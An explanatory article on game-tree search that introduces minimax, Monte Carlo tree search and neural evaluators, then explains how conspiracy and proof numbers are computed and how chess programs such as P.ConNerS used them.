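# Conspiracy numbers as a count of the evaluations an adversary must corrupt

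## How does a program turn many estimates into one move?

Programs that play chess, Go and similar games choose a move by looking ahead. From the current position, the program works through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. At some point it stops, estimates how good each position where it stopped is, and combines the estimates into a single choice. Any of these estimates may be wrong. In 1988 the computer scientist David McAllester introduced the conspiracy number, which measures how much the choice depends on the estimates by counting how many must change before the result changes.

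The games considered here have two players, no dice and no hidden cards, and what one player wins the other loses. All the possible courses of such a game form a game tree. The root is the current position, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, from which the opponent's legal moves branch in turn, until every branch ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A program that could examine the whole tree would not need estimates. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) points out that one could work backward from the final positions to find whether any position is won, drawn or lost with best play.

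A program can easily search every line of play in noughts and crosses, which has only 255,168 possible games. For chess, Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves by each side, which gives about 10^120 lines of play. A machine that calculated one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Go is even harder to search, because a player has around 200 legal moves, compared with around 35 in the middle of a chess game, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs.

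Faster computers help less than one might expect, because each extra turn multiplies the number of positions to search. On the best hardware, the chess program Stockfish can search over 500 million positions per second. At 30 moves per position, it could cover every line six turns deep (counting each side's turn separately) in about a second and a half, but ten turns deep would take two weeks. So programs stop early, at positions called the leaves of the search tree. The game is usually not over at a leaf, so the rules supply no result there, and the program has to estimate one using a function called the evaluator.

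### Minimax

In the smallest useful case, the program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The search stops there, with four leaves. The evaluator scores each leaf in pawns from the program's side, so +1 means the program is about a pawn ahead.

| Program's move | Leaf after first reply | Leaf after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +1 |
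| B | −2 | +8 | −2 |

The best leaf is the +8 under B, but the program can't force it because the opponent picks the reply. B is a trap that wins a great deal if the opponent falls into it and loses two pawns if not. At the opponent's turn, the program therefore takes the minimum of the values below, which is +1 for A and −2 for B. At its own turn it takes the maximum, +1, and plays A. In a deeper tree, the program applies this procedure, called minimax, level by level from the leaves up until each move at the root has one value. The move with the highest value is the root decision.

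Some of the leaves are irrelevant. Suppose the program has established that A is worth +1, and the first leaf it examines under B comes out at −2. The opponent can hold B to −2 whatever the other reply leads to, so the program can skip the last leaf. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, saves chess programs a great deal of work. By Plaat's formula for the best case, about 2,000 leaves are enough to settle the value of a tree with a million.

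### From hand-written evaluators to neural networks

Shannon also wrote down one of the first evaluators for chess. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each pawn with one of three standard weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for every legal move, and subtracts the same sum for the other side. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates and expected exceptions to every rule of this kind. It was already obvious in 1950 that such a formula can fail during an exchange of pieces. Midway through a queen exchange, one side is a queen ahead for one turn, so counting pieces at that moment gives an error of nine points. The remedy was to keep calculating until the captures are over and only then evaluate.

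For decades, evaluators remained weighted sums of features that people had chosen, and only the number of features grew. The team behind Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, spent years refining its evaluator.

A neural network also turns a position into a number, but nobody writes its rules. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit many examples. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced such a network as an alternative to the hand-written formula, with the same alpha-beta search using either one. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written formula. The network in Stockfish 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions.

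Go programs adopted networks earlier, and their networks do more. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose single network has two outputs. The value output estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, which many programs convert into a chance of winning. The policy output gives each move a probability, which is high for moves that look worth trying. DeepMind's earlier Go programs used a separate network for each job, and Google DeepMind (2017) merged the two in AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

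The program learns by playing games against itself, starting with random weights and using no human games. For every position in a finished game, training pushes the value output toward the game's actual result and the policy output toward the moves that the search ended up favoring. The improved network then plays the next games, and the process repeats. KataGo, the open-source Go program that most of the later evidence concerns, learned this way. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo's main run played 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors.

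Learning values from game results is noisy. A whole game yields one bit, win or loss, so a good position gets the label "lost" if the player blundered a hundred moves later. When a game is lost because the network misjudged one corner of the board, the result alone doesn't indicate which corner. Wu partly fixed this by training the network to also predict the final owner of every point on the board, so that the correction applies to the area where the mistake was.

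### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax never worked well for Go because there are too many moves and hand-written evaluators were poor, partly because a Go position is seldom quiet enough to judge by static features. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* introduced the method that replaced it. His program, Crazy Stone, judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game many times and averaging the scores (hence "Monte Carlo"), rather than by using a hand-written evaluator. Programs like AlphaZero and KataGo keep the tree but use a neural network to estimate the value of a position instead of playing random games.

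The search grows its tree one position at a time. Each round, or simulation, has four steps:

1. *Select.* Start at the root and walk down the tree, at each position following the move with the highest selection score.
2. *Expand.* On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it as a new leaf.
3. *Evaluate.* Run the network on the new leaf to get its value and its move probabilities.
4. *Back up.* Carry the value back along the path to the root. Every position on the path adds one to its count of simulations and updates its average value.

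All the cleverness is in the selection score. Wu gives KataGo's version as

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average value found so far beneath the move, P is the probability from the policy output, n is the number of simulations that have gone through this move, and N is the number that have gone through all the moves from that position together. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the policy output recommends and the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as n grows. At the opponent's turns the values count from the opponent's side, so the search follows the replies that hurt the program most.

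The two terms can favor different moves. Suppose 90 simulations have gone through move C, which has an average value of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.7, and 10 have gone through move D, which has an average value of 0.50 and a policy probability of 0.3. C scores about 0.68 and D scores 0.80, so the next simulation goes to D even though D has the lower average. If neither average changes, D gets eight simulations in a row before C is ahead again. If D turns out to be better than it looked, its average rises and it keeps getting more simulations.

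When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most simulations rather than the one with the highest average. A high average may come from a few lucky results, as Plaat explains, but a move gets many simulations only if it keeps doing well.

A move's visit count is the number of simulations behind it, and visits are also the usual measure of how much a program searched before it moved. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. Go players in the forum thread *KataGo V1.3* (2020) distinguish visits from playouts. Playouts are only the new simulations, while visits by convention also include the part of the tree left over from the previous turn. The two are the same for a single position analysed from scratch.

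In the four-leaf tree, the leaves average 2 for A and 3 for B, so a program that weighted all leaves equally would choose B, even though the opponent could then make the reply that leads to −2. Monte Carlo tree search avoids this mistake because, as simulations accumulate, a growing share of those through B follow that reply, and B's average falls toward −2. With few simulations the average is still inaccurate, but so are the alternatives. Coulom compared estimates from short searches on a small Go board with estimates from searches twice as long. After 128 simulations, the average was about 3 points too low, while the value of the best-looking move was 37 points too high, because at that stage a move looks best mostly by luck.

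### When the estimates are wrong

Whether an error changes the program's move depends less on its size than on which leaf it affects and which other errors accompany it. In the earlier tree with four leaves, if the evaluator scores the −2 leaf as +2, B's value rises to +2 and the program plays B. If it scores the +8 leaf as +80, a far bigger error, B's value and the program's move stay the same. If both replies to B led to −2, overrating one of them would have no effect, because the opponent could still choose the other. The evaluator would have to overrate both to make B look attractive. A single error could still make the program play B if the evaluator underrated one of the leaves under A.

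Minimax picks out extreme values, so it also tends to pick out the leaves with the largest errors. This is a known weakness, although Plaat notes that deeper search seldom makes play worse in practice. Silver and colleagues give this weakness as a reason to prefer averaging, because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest of them to the root. That is plausible as long as the errors point in different directions. If the network overrates every position that has a certain shape, averaging over a thousand of them does not reduce the error.

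KataGo sometimes stays wrong even after a long search. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested it on Go endgame puzzles for which another program can compute perfect play. On 126 fairly easy positions, with 100 visits, it found a correct move 98% of the time. On 22 harder ones, from a book on the mathematics of Go, it found one 74% of the time. In one of the hard puzzles, only one move wins. KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, including the winning one, and after 25,600 visits nearly all of the search had gone into a losing move. Adding more leaves didn't help because the network misjudged those too.

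Coulom had already warned against treating the estimates in a tree as independent. A reply that refutes one move is likely to refute the moves next to it, so an evaluator that misjudges that reply will probably be wrong at several leaves.

Shannon saw that a program which always plays the same move in the same position can lose the same game repeatedly to anyone who has beaten it once, and suggested that it choose at random among moves of nearly equal value. This protects against a repeated game, but does much less against an opponent who has found a whole class of positions that the evaluator gets wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo by a program that had learned to beat it. It therefore matters how many of the estimates behind any root decision must be wrong before the move changes, and whether they go wrong separately or together.

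## What is a conspiracy number, and how is it computed?

In the four-leaf tree, a single wrong estimate could change the program's move. McAllester's *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search* (1988) introduced a general way to count the errors needed. The conspiracy number of a possible root value v is the smallest number of leaves in the search tree whose values must change for minimax to give the root the value v. A set of leaves that can together produce this result is called a conspiracy. The root's current value requires no changes, so its conspiracy number is 0.

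McAllester treated the count as a measure of how accurate the root value of an unfinished tree is, and proposed growing the tree to raise the count. Each leaf in a conspiracy can change by any amount, so moving a leaf from 1 to 6 counts as one change, and so does moving it from 5 to 6. The definition also assumes that the leaves change to whatever values do the most damage. Because the count assumes this worst case, it can be read as the number of errors an adversary needs.

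### Counting from the leaves up

A program can compute a conspiracy number level by level, just as it computes the minimax value. Trying every possible set of leaves would take too long in all but small trees, since a thousand leaves form about 166 million sets of three. *Sibling Conspiracy Number Search* (Pawlewicz and Hayward, 2015), a paper about a program for the board game Hex, gives the full rules. Each node has two numbers for a given v: the fewest leaves below it that must change to raise its value to at least v, and the fewest that must change to lower it to at most v.

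| Node | Cost of raising it to at least v | Cost of lowering it to at most v |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf that is already there | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf that is not there, value estimated | 1 | 1 |
| Leaf that is not there, value certain | infinite | infinite |
| Program to move | smallest cost among the children | sum of the children's costs |
| Opponent to move | sum of the children's costs | smallest cost among the children |

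At the program's turn, raising any one child to v also raises the node to v, so the node needs only as many changed evaluations as the child that needs the fewest. At the opponent's turn, a single child below v keeps the node below v, so every child must reach v, and the node needs the sum of the changes its children need. Lowering a node works the same way with the two players swapped.

If the game is over at a leaf, as after checkmate, the rules determine the leaf's value, so the evaluator can't get it wrong. The leaf therefore has an infinite conspiracy number for any other value and is never part of a conspiracy.

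### A tree with eight leaves

Suppose the program can play A or B, the opponent has two replies to each move, and the program has two answers to each reply. The search stops there, with eight leaves. The opponent's replies to A lead to positions A1 and A2, and the replies to B lead to B1 and B2.

| Position after the reply | Leaves | Value of the position | Value of the program's move |
|---|---|---|---|
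| A1 | 5, 4 | 5 | A is worth 5 |
| A2 | 6, 5 | 6 | |
| B1 | 2, 1 | 2 | B is worth 1 |
| B2 | 1, 0 | 1 | |

The program plays A, and the root is worth 5. To find the fewest leaves that must change to raise the root to 6, we count the changes needed under each move. Under A, A2 is already worth 6 and needs no changes, while A1 is worth 5 and needs one leaf to rise to 6. The opponent chooses between A1 and A2, so both must be worth at least 6, and A needs 0 + 1 = 1 change. Under B, neither reply leads to a position worth 6, and each needs one change, so B needs 1 + 1 = 2. The program chooses between A and B, so only one of them has to reach 6, and the root needs the smaller number of changes, 1.

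Lowering the root to 4 also takes one change, to the 5 in A1. Lowering it to 3 takes two, because the 4 next to it then has to fall as well. Repeating the calculation for other values gives the whole set:

| Value for the root | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy number | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The conspiracy numbers never fall as v moves further from 5, because any set of changes that lowers the root to 3 also lowers it past 4. A number can change only where v passes the value of a leaf, so Pawlewicz and Hayward store each node's numbers as a step function and record only the steps. This lets their program compute the numbers for every v in one pass up the tree.

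The staircase is steeper on the left. Two changes are enough to raise the root to any target, but lowering it below 0 takes four. This is because the program has two turns in this tree and the opponent has one, and each of the program's turns makes the root harder to lower. Vu, Ishitobi and colleagues avoided this imbalance in *Using Conspiracy Numbers for Improving Move Selection in Minimax Game-Tree Search* by computing conspiracy numbers only for searches of even depth. A program may also use just two numbers instead of a staircase. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, McAllester and Deniz Yuret later fixed a margin and counted the changes needed to lower the root by that amount and the changes needed to raise it by that amount. In this tree, a margin of 1 takes one change in each direction, and a margin of 2 takes two.

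A single leaf whose value is certain can make a large difference to the conspiracy number. If the 5 in A1 were the final score of a finished game, A1 could never fall below 5. Lowering A to 4 would then require both leaves in A2 to fall, so the conspiracy number would rise from 1 to 2.

### From the value to the move

A program uses the root value only to choose a move. In the tree above, one error can change the root value to 6 or to 4, but the program plays A in either case. So a low conspiracy number for a nearby value does not show that the move is easy to change. An adversary needs to know the decision conspiracy number, which is the smallest number of leaf changes that makes the search select another move.

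The recursion is enough to compute the decision conspiracy number. For the program to choose B, B must end up worth more than A (assuming the program keeps A if they tie). That happens exactly when there is some threshold t such that A is worth at most t and B is worth more than t. A and B have separate leaves, so for a given t, the number of evaluations the adversary must corrupt is the minimum needed to lower A to t plus the minimum needed to raise B above t. The decision conspiracy number is the smallest of these sums over all t.

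| Threshold t | Cost of lowering A to at most t | Cost of raising B above t | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Thresholds outside this range don't lower the count, so the answer is 2. Changing only one move's value takes the fewest leaves, either by lowering A below B or by raising B above A. Moving both values to a point in between takes more. Six of the 28 possible pairs of leaves can reverse the order of A and B: both leaves of A1, both leaves of A2, or one leaf from B1 together with one from B2. If the program had more than two moves, we would repeat the calculation for each rival to A and take the smallest result. In the earlier four-leaf tree, where overrating the −2 leaf was enough, the decision conspiracy number is 1.

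Lorenz, Rottmann and colleagues (1995), who built a chess program around conspiracy numbers, had already used this idea. The Chessprogramming wiki article *Conspiracy Number Search* defines their "extended conspiracy numbers" as the smallest number of leaves whose values must change to change the decision at the root.

Because the count ignores the size of an error, it can make a decision look weaker than it is. Here A leads B by 4 points. The error in a minimax value is never larger than the largest error at a leaf, so if every estimate were accurate to within 2 points, A would be worth at least 3 and B at most 3, and the program would still play A even if all eight estimates were wrong. To limit the size of errors, we can treat any leaf that cannot plausibly reach v as certain and use the same recursion. But it's hard to know what limit to set, especially for a learned evaluator.

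### Errors needed and separate plans

The number of evaluations an adversary must corrupt to break a bound on a value is also the number of separate plans that guarantee the bound.

To show that a position is worth at least v, the program needs only a strategy: a move for each of its own turns that can arise, chosen so that play ends at a leaf worth at least v whatever the opponent replies. *Alpha-Beta-Conspiracy Search* (McAllester and Yuret, 2002) describes how a strategy for the maximizing player establishes a lower bound on the root value, and one for the minimizing player establishes an upper bound. Plaat calls these strategies solution trees and calculates that they have roughly the square root of the number of leaves in the full tree. With 30 moves per position and a search six turns deep, the full tree has 729 million leaves and a strategy has 27,000.

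In the eight-leaf tree, one strategy is to play A and then go to the 5 in A1 or the 6 in A2, depending on the reply. This proves that the root is worth at least 5. Another strategy is to play A and then go to the other leaf, the 4 or the 5, which proves only that the root is worth at least 4. The two strategies are leaf-disjoint, meaning they share no leaf, and either one is enough to prove that the root is worth at least 4. An adversary must therefore change at least two leaves to get the root below 4. The recursion also gave two as the number of changes needed to lower the root to 3.

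For any node in a tree, the smallest number of leaf evaluations that must change to bring its value below v equals the largest number of leaf-disjoint strategies proving that it is worth at least v.

- **At a leaf**, suppose the estimate is at least v. One change breaks the bound, and the leaf is itself the only strategy, so both numbers are 1. If the estimate is below v, both are 0.
- **At the program's turn**, every child has to fall below v, so the costs add up. A strategy follows only one child, and strategies through different children can't share a leaf, so the numbers of strategies add up too.
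- **At the opponent's turn**, one child below v is enough, so the smallest cost counts. A strategy has to contain a plan for every child. If three children have 3, 5 and 4 disjoint plans, one can join a plan from each into a full strategy three times before the first child runs out. The smallest number counts here as well.

The two numbers are equal at the leaves and follow the same rules up the tree, so they are equal at the root. The argument also covers leaves whose values are certain, provided any number of strategies may share them, since no adversary can corrupt them. The same argument holds for upper bounds with the players swapped.

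Each sum in the table of thresholds is therefore the number of disjoint strategies by which the program can get more than t from A, plus the number by which the opponent can hold B to t or less. At t = 2, the program has two such strategies and the opponent has two. At t = 5, the program has none, and only the opponent's two strategies for holding B to 5 or less protect the decision. Doerr and Lorenz (2006) found in *Error Propagation in Game Trees* that the number of leaf-disjoint strategies is also the key quantity when errors at the leaves are random.

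### Proof numbers

The calculation is much simpler if the program only needs to determine whether it can force a win. Each leaf is then known to be a win, known not to be a win, or unknown, and each node needs two numbers instead of one for each possible value. Victor Allis developed proof-number search for this case. A node's proof number is the smallest number of unknown leaves that must turn out to be wins for the node to be a proven win. Its disproof number is the smallest number of unknown leaves that must turn out not to be wins for the node to be proven not to be a win.

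Proof and disproof numbers follow the same rules as raising and lowering a value. At the program's turn, a position's proof number is the smallest of its children's proof numbers, and its disproof number is the sum of their disproof numbers. At the opponent's turn, the proof number is the sum and the disproof number is the smallest. An unknown leaf has 1 for both. A known win has a proof number of 0 and an infinite disproof number, and a known failure has the reverse.

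In a tree of the same shape as the earlier eight-leaf one, but with every leaf unknown, each pair of leaves has a proof number of 1 and a disproof number of 2. A and B each have 2 and 2, and the root has 2 and 4. The search walks down from the root, taking the child with the smallest proof number at the program's turns and the smallest disproof number at the opponent's. Ties can be broken either way. If the search reaches the first leaf of A1 and finds a win, the program can win against the first reply, and the root's proof number falls to 1. The next walk goes to A2, because the opponent can no longer avoid losing in A1. If the leaf there is also a win, the program has proved a forced win after looking at two of the eight leaves. If the first leaf had not been a win, the root's proof number would have stayed at 2 and its disproof number would have dropped from 4 to 3.

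A leaf often turns out to be an unfinished position, and the search then adds the positions that follow it as new leaves. *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*, a survey by Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues of the method's first twenty years, notes that the search follows the same four steps as Monte Carlo tree search but carries proof and disproof numbers back to the root instead of average values.

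The walk is meant to find a leaf that helps prove the root if the leaf is a win and helps disprove the root if it isn't. Such a leaf always exists while the root is undecided because, as Chessprogramming wiki's *Proof-Number Search* explains, any smallest set of leaves that would prove the root overlaps any smallest set that would disprove it. Otherwise, every leaf in the first set could be a win and every leaf in the second a failure, and the root would be both a win and not a win.

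Proof numbers differ from conspiracy numbers more in purpose than in arithmetic. A conspiracy number counts estimates that would have to be wrong, while a proof number counts questions still open and so also estimates how much work a proof will take. Basic proof-number search needs only the rules of the game, not an evaluator, and it's good at finding wins that are narrow but very deep. Allis first used proof and disproof numbers while solving Connect Four, and still called them conspiracy numbers. Kishimoto and colleagues report that later programs of this family helped to prove that checkers is a draw with best play, and found forced mates of more than a thousand moves in shogi (Japanese chess). Proof-number search is weaker at choosing moves. Pawlewicz and Hayward note that it can play badly early in a game, when every position has about the same number of moves and the counts give little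 guidance.

Conspiracy numbers can also be used in searches without an opponent, such as theorem proving. A theorem prover works backward from the statement it wants to prove. Several rules may yield that statement, and each may require several other statements to be proved first. The prover needs only one of these rules, as a player needs only one winning move, but it must prove everything that rule requires, as a player must have an answer to every reply. Elkan (1989), in *Conspiracy Numbers and Caching for Searching And/Or Trees and Theorem-Proving*, used conspiracy numbers to guide such a search. Elkan's prover also recorded which goals it had proved and which it had failed to prove. It could reuse an entry for any special case of that goal, so a proof that every number divides itself would also settle whether 7 divides 7. In Elkan's experiments, the conspiracy numbers helped, but the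 record of earlier results helped more.

### When two lines of play reach the same position

Game programs keep a similar record because different lines of play often lead to the same position. Players call this a transposition. In chess it usually happens when a player makes the same two moves in the opposite order. In a game like Nim, taking one counter from a heap and then two leaves the same heap as taking two and then one. Once a program recognizes transpositions, its search tree becomes a graph in which some nodes have more than one parent. The recursion adds up the conspiracy numbers of separate branches on the assumption that they have separate leaves, which is no longer true.

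Both B1 and B2 have a leaf worth 1. Suppose these leaves are the same position. If the evaluator overrates it as 6, then B1, B2 and B all become worth 6, and the program abandons A because of one wrong estimate. The recursion still gives a decision conspiracy number of 2, because it counts the shared leaf once under each reply.

The equality with leaf-disjoint strategies also fails. Suppose the program has three moves, and three leaves X, Y and Z are all worth at least v. The opponent can choose X or Y after the first move, Y or Z after the second, and X or Z after the third.

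| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of breaking the bound according to the recursion | 3 |
| True number of leaves that must change | 2 |
| Largest number of leaf-disjoint strategies | 1 |

The recursion counts three changes, one for each move. But changing any two leaves is enough, because every move lets the opponent reach at least one of them. No two strategies are disjoint, because any two moves share a leaf. For a bound on the root value, the true number always lies between the largest number of disjoint strategies and the recursion's count. The recursion finds a real conspiracy but may count some members more than once, so it may overstate how many errors an adversary needs but never understates it.

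For the choice between two moves, the formula can also give too low a number. Suppose A leads only to a leaf X, worth 5, while after B the opponent can choose between X and another leaf worth 0. B is worth 0, and since the opponent can always choose X, B can never be worth more than A. The formula nevertheless gives a decision conspiracy number of 1, because lowering X to −1 would put A below B's current value. It doesn't account for the same change lowering B to −1 as well.

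The recursion can greatly overcount. Müller (2001), in *Proof-Set Search*, gives a small example in which it returns a proof number of 4 when the true number is 1, and shows how to make the gap arbitrarily large. Gao (2021), in *On Computation Complexity of True Proof Number Search*, constructs a layered graph in which the computed number grows as a factorial while the true number stays at 1. The recursion gives 24 with five layers and would give more than 3.6 million with eleven. As a result, a search that picks the smallest number will avoid a position it could have solved by examining a single leaf.

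No quick method is likely to remove the error completely. Gao proved that finding the exact proof number in such a graph is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a graph. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "x is false or y is true". In the graph, the top node requires all of its children, which are one node for each variable and one for each clause. A variable's node needs one of two leaves, "x is true" or "x is false". A clause's node needs any one of those same leaves that would satisfy the clause. With n variables, proving the top node takes at least n leaves. Exactly n are enough only if the leaves chosen for the variables also satisfy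 every clause, so anyone who can compute the exact proof number can solve the puzzle. In one of Gao's examples, with three variables and three clauses, the true proof number is 3 but the recursion gives 6.

According to Müller, the exact methods Martin Schijf developed in the 1990s were too slow even for small graphs from noughts and crosses. Müller's method passes sets of leaves up the graph instead of their sizes. Where the recursion would add two numbers, the program merges two sets, so a leaf that appears in both is counted once. The result is never worse than the ordinary count on the same graph, but it takes more memory and time to compute. It isn't always exact, because at each choice the program keeps the smallest set it has, and a slightly larger one might have overlapped more with sets elsewhere. In one of Müller's graphs, three leaves would be enough, but the method gives nine.

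Pawlewicz and Hayward accept the inaccuracy. Transpositions already make large counts unreliable, so their program merges steps of the staircase that are close in height, such as 100 and 101. The method still works well for deciding where to search next, even when it merges steps that differ by a quarter. To guarantee that a bound on the root value holds despite a given number of errors, one can count leaf-disjoint strategies instead. If a program finds k of them, an adversary has to corrupt at least k leaves to break the bound, even if the graph contains transpositions.

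## How have programs used conspiracy numbers, and what did they gain?

McAllester introduced the conspiracy number to help a program decide which leaf to examine next. The resulting method, conspiracy number search, stores the whole tree in memory and extends it wherever the root value rests on too few estimates. As Vu and colleagues describe it, the programmer chooses two settings. The threshold T is the largest number of changes that still counts as plausible, and the width W is how narrow the range of plausible values must become before the search stops. The search then repeats four steps:

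1. *Count.* Compute the conspiracy number of every value the root could take. A value is plausible if its number is T or less.
2. *Check.* Stop if the plausible values fit within a range of width W.
3. *Expand.* Otherwise, take the highest or the lowest plausible value, whichever needs more changes, and pick a leaf from a smallest conspiracy that would produce it. Add the positions one move further on as new leaves.
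4. *Update.* Evaluate the new leaves, carry the results up to the root and start again.

In the earlier eight-leaf tree, the root is worth 5, and changing one leaf's value is enough to bring it to 4 or 6. With T = 1, the plausible values are therefore 4, 5 and 6. Suppose the search has to continue until 5 is the only plausible value. To keep the example short, suppose also that each expansion adds two leaves, both with the same estimate as their parent.

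| Leaf expanded | New leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 in A1 | 5, 5 | 6 is still plausible, because the 4 in A1 could rise to 6 |
| The 4 in A1 | 4, 4 | 6 now takes two changes and drops out |
| The first new 5 | 5, 5 | 4 is still plausible, because the other new 5 could fall |
| The second new 5 | 5, 5 | 4 now takes two changes and drops out |

All four expansions happened below A1. The deepest lines there are now five turns long, while the rest of the tree still stops at three. The search expanded nothing below B because raising B to 6 already took two changes.

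The trees grow deep and narrow because the count rises quickly where a player has several good moves and slowly where there is only one. When the program has three good moves, it takes three errors to lower the position's value, and the search can stop there. A single error is enough when there is only one good move, so the search has to continue below it. The search therefore goes deepest along forced lines, such as a series of checks and captures. Near the root, it gradually rules out the bad moves, according to a summary of *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search*.

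### Problems in practice

New estimates rarely match old ones as closely as they do in the table. If one of the first two new leaves had been 2, A1 would have dropped to 4, the root would have dropped with it, and the search would have had to start ruling out the values around 4.

This happens constantly when an evaluator makes fine distinctions. If scores come in hundredths of a pawn, there are 2,001 possible root values between −10 and +10, and a new leaf will almost never get the same value as the position before it. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that fine-grained values made conspiracy number search inefficient and unstable. Coarser values would avoid the problem, but a program needs the small differences to play well in quiet positions, where no capture is imminent.

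Evaluating each leaf also took a lot of computation. Alpha-beta programs can often stop calculating captures at a leaf early because they already have bounds on the values that could affect the choice. Early versions of conspiracy number search had no such bounds, so they had to calculate the captures at each leaf in full.

The search also spends time walking through the stored tree to find the next leaf. *Parallel Game-Tree Search with Conspiracy Numbers* tested four ways of dividing the work among several processors. The best, which combined two of the others, made the search 6.3 times as fast. Evaluating a position's successors in parallel made it only 4.5 times as fast on 10 processors, partly because of the time spent walking through the tree.

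Jonathan Schaeffer and Norbert Klingbeil published some of the first studies of the method, between 1988 and 1990. Vu and colleagues count this work among several analyses that exposed drawbacks and suggested improvements, and judge that the method never had much success. Van der Meulen (1990), another of these analysts, was more hopeful. In his experiments, SSS*, an established algorithm that he rated above alpha-beta, looked like a weak version of conspiracy number search. But he described the form that tournament programs could use as "somewhat restricted".

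### A separate depth for each player

McAllester and Deniz Yuret then looked for a way to return to alpha-beta search while keeping the idea behind conspiracy numbers. Ordinary alpha-beta searches every line to the same depth. Programmers had long known that forced moves should be searched more deeply, and McAllester and Yuret noticed that it also matters which side's moves are forced.

Alpha-beta-conspiracy search, or ABC search, keeps two depths for each position, one for each player's strategy. Suppose the program has only one good move at some point in a line, while the opponent has many good replies. The program's strategy for securing a minimum value depends on that one move, and the program has no good alternative if the estimate behind it is wrong. The search should therefore go deeper before relying on the lower bound. The number of good replies the opponent has does not affect this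 bound, because the program's strategy must answer all of them anyway. The upper bound depends on the opponent's strategy, which must answer every move by the program and is fragile only where the opponent has a single good reply.

This takes much less computation than McAllester's original procedure because it doesn't need a conspiracy number for every possible value. But it had few users. The paper dates from 1993 and stayed on McAllester's web page until Schaeffer persuaded him to send it to a journal, which published it in 2002. Vu and colleagues knew of hardly any analysis or application of the method.

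On a page at TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, McAllester writes that conspiracy numbers and ABC search influenced the design of Deep Blue. The two projects did share ideas. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Conspiracy Numbers*, the margin that McAllester and Yuret used to define their counts is named after singular extensions, a method that searches a move more deeply when it is far better than every alternative. Two of the three inventors of singular extensions, Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu, went on to build Deep Blue, so in this case McAllester and Yuret borrowed from Deep Blue's future builders. McAllester also doesn't say how much conspiracy numbers strengthened Deep Blue, so its victory over Kasparov is weak evidence for them.

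### P.ConNerS

A group at the University of Paderborn made the most determined attempt to build a strong chess program around conspiracy numbers. Their method, Controlled Conspiracy Number Search, starts with a requirement at the root, such as that no single wrong leaf evaluation may change the move, and turns it into targets for the positions further down the tree.

The four-leaf tree shows how the targets work. A leads to leaves worth +1 and +3, B leads to leaves worth −2 and +8, and one error can change the choice of A. The choice is safe against one error if, for some value, say 0, the program has two leaf-disjoint strategies for getting at least 0 from A and the opponent has two for holding B to 0 or less.

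Under A, the opponent picks the reply, so both leaves get a target of 2. Under B, the opponent would choose the reply that leads to −2, so that leaf gets a target of 2 and the search can ignore the +8. A single leaf can supply only one strategy, so the search expands all three leaves that have a target. If the program then finds two moves from the +1 position that each keep the value at 0 or more, each move supplies one strategy and together they meet the target. If it finds only one, that move gets the whole target of 2 and the search goes deeper below it.

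This procedure selects a whole set of leaves at a time, rather than one as McAllester's does, which makes it easier to share the work among processors. Lorenz and colleagues found it stronger than alpha-beta on a standard set of tactical test positions, as one would expect, since tactics consist largely of forced moves. Their program Ulysses CCN also played a complete computer tournament with respectable results, which showed that the method could handle quieter positions too.

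Ulf Lorenz then wrote P.ConNerS, short for "Parallel Controlled Conspiracy Number Search". According to the program's own site, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *P.ConNerS*, the search tries to guarantee the same result even if one leaf value changes, and is comparable to a large, coordinated set of singular extensions. Leaf values were already more reliable than bare estimates. The program computed each one with a small alpha-beta search two turns deep, according to ICGA's *P.ConNerS*, a page of the International Computer Games Association.

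P.ConNerS had mixed early results. In February 1999, it won a computer tournament in Paderborn. Szolnoki (1999), in *8. Internationales Computerschachturnier*, reported that 14 programmers from four countries took part. At the world computer championship that June, it scored only 3 points from 7 games. At that year's grandmaster tournament in Lippstadt, it won three games, drew four and lost four, according to the game records in *P.ConNerS (Computer)*.

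P.ConNerS returned to Lippstadt in July 2000 and won the tournament. Its 11 human opponents had an average Elo rating of 2522, which is about grandmaster level. Universität Siegen's *The chess program P.ConNerS* describes this as the first time a program had won an official grandmaster tournament. It lost only to Roman Slobodjan, a former junior world champion, and the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman. Its overall record implies six wins, three draws and two losses, for a performance rating of about 2650.

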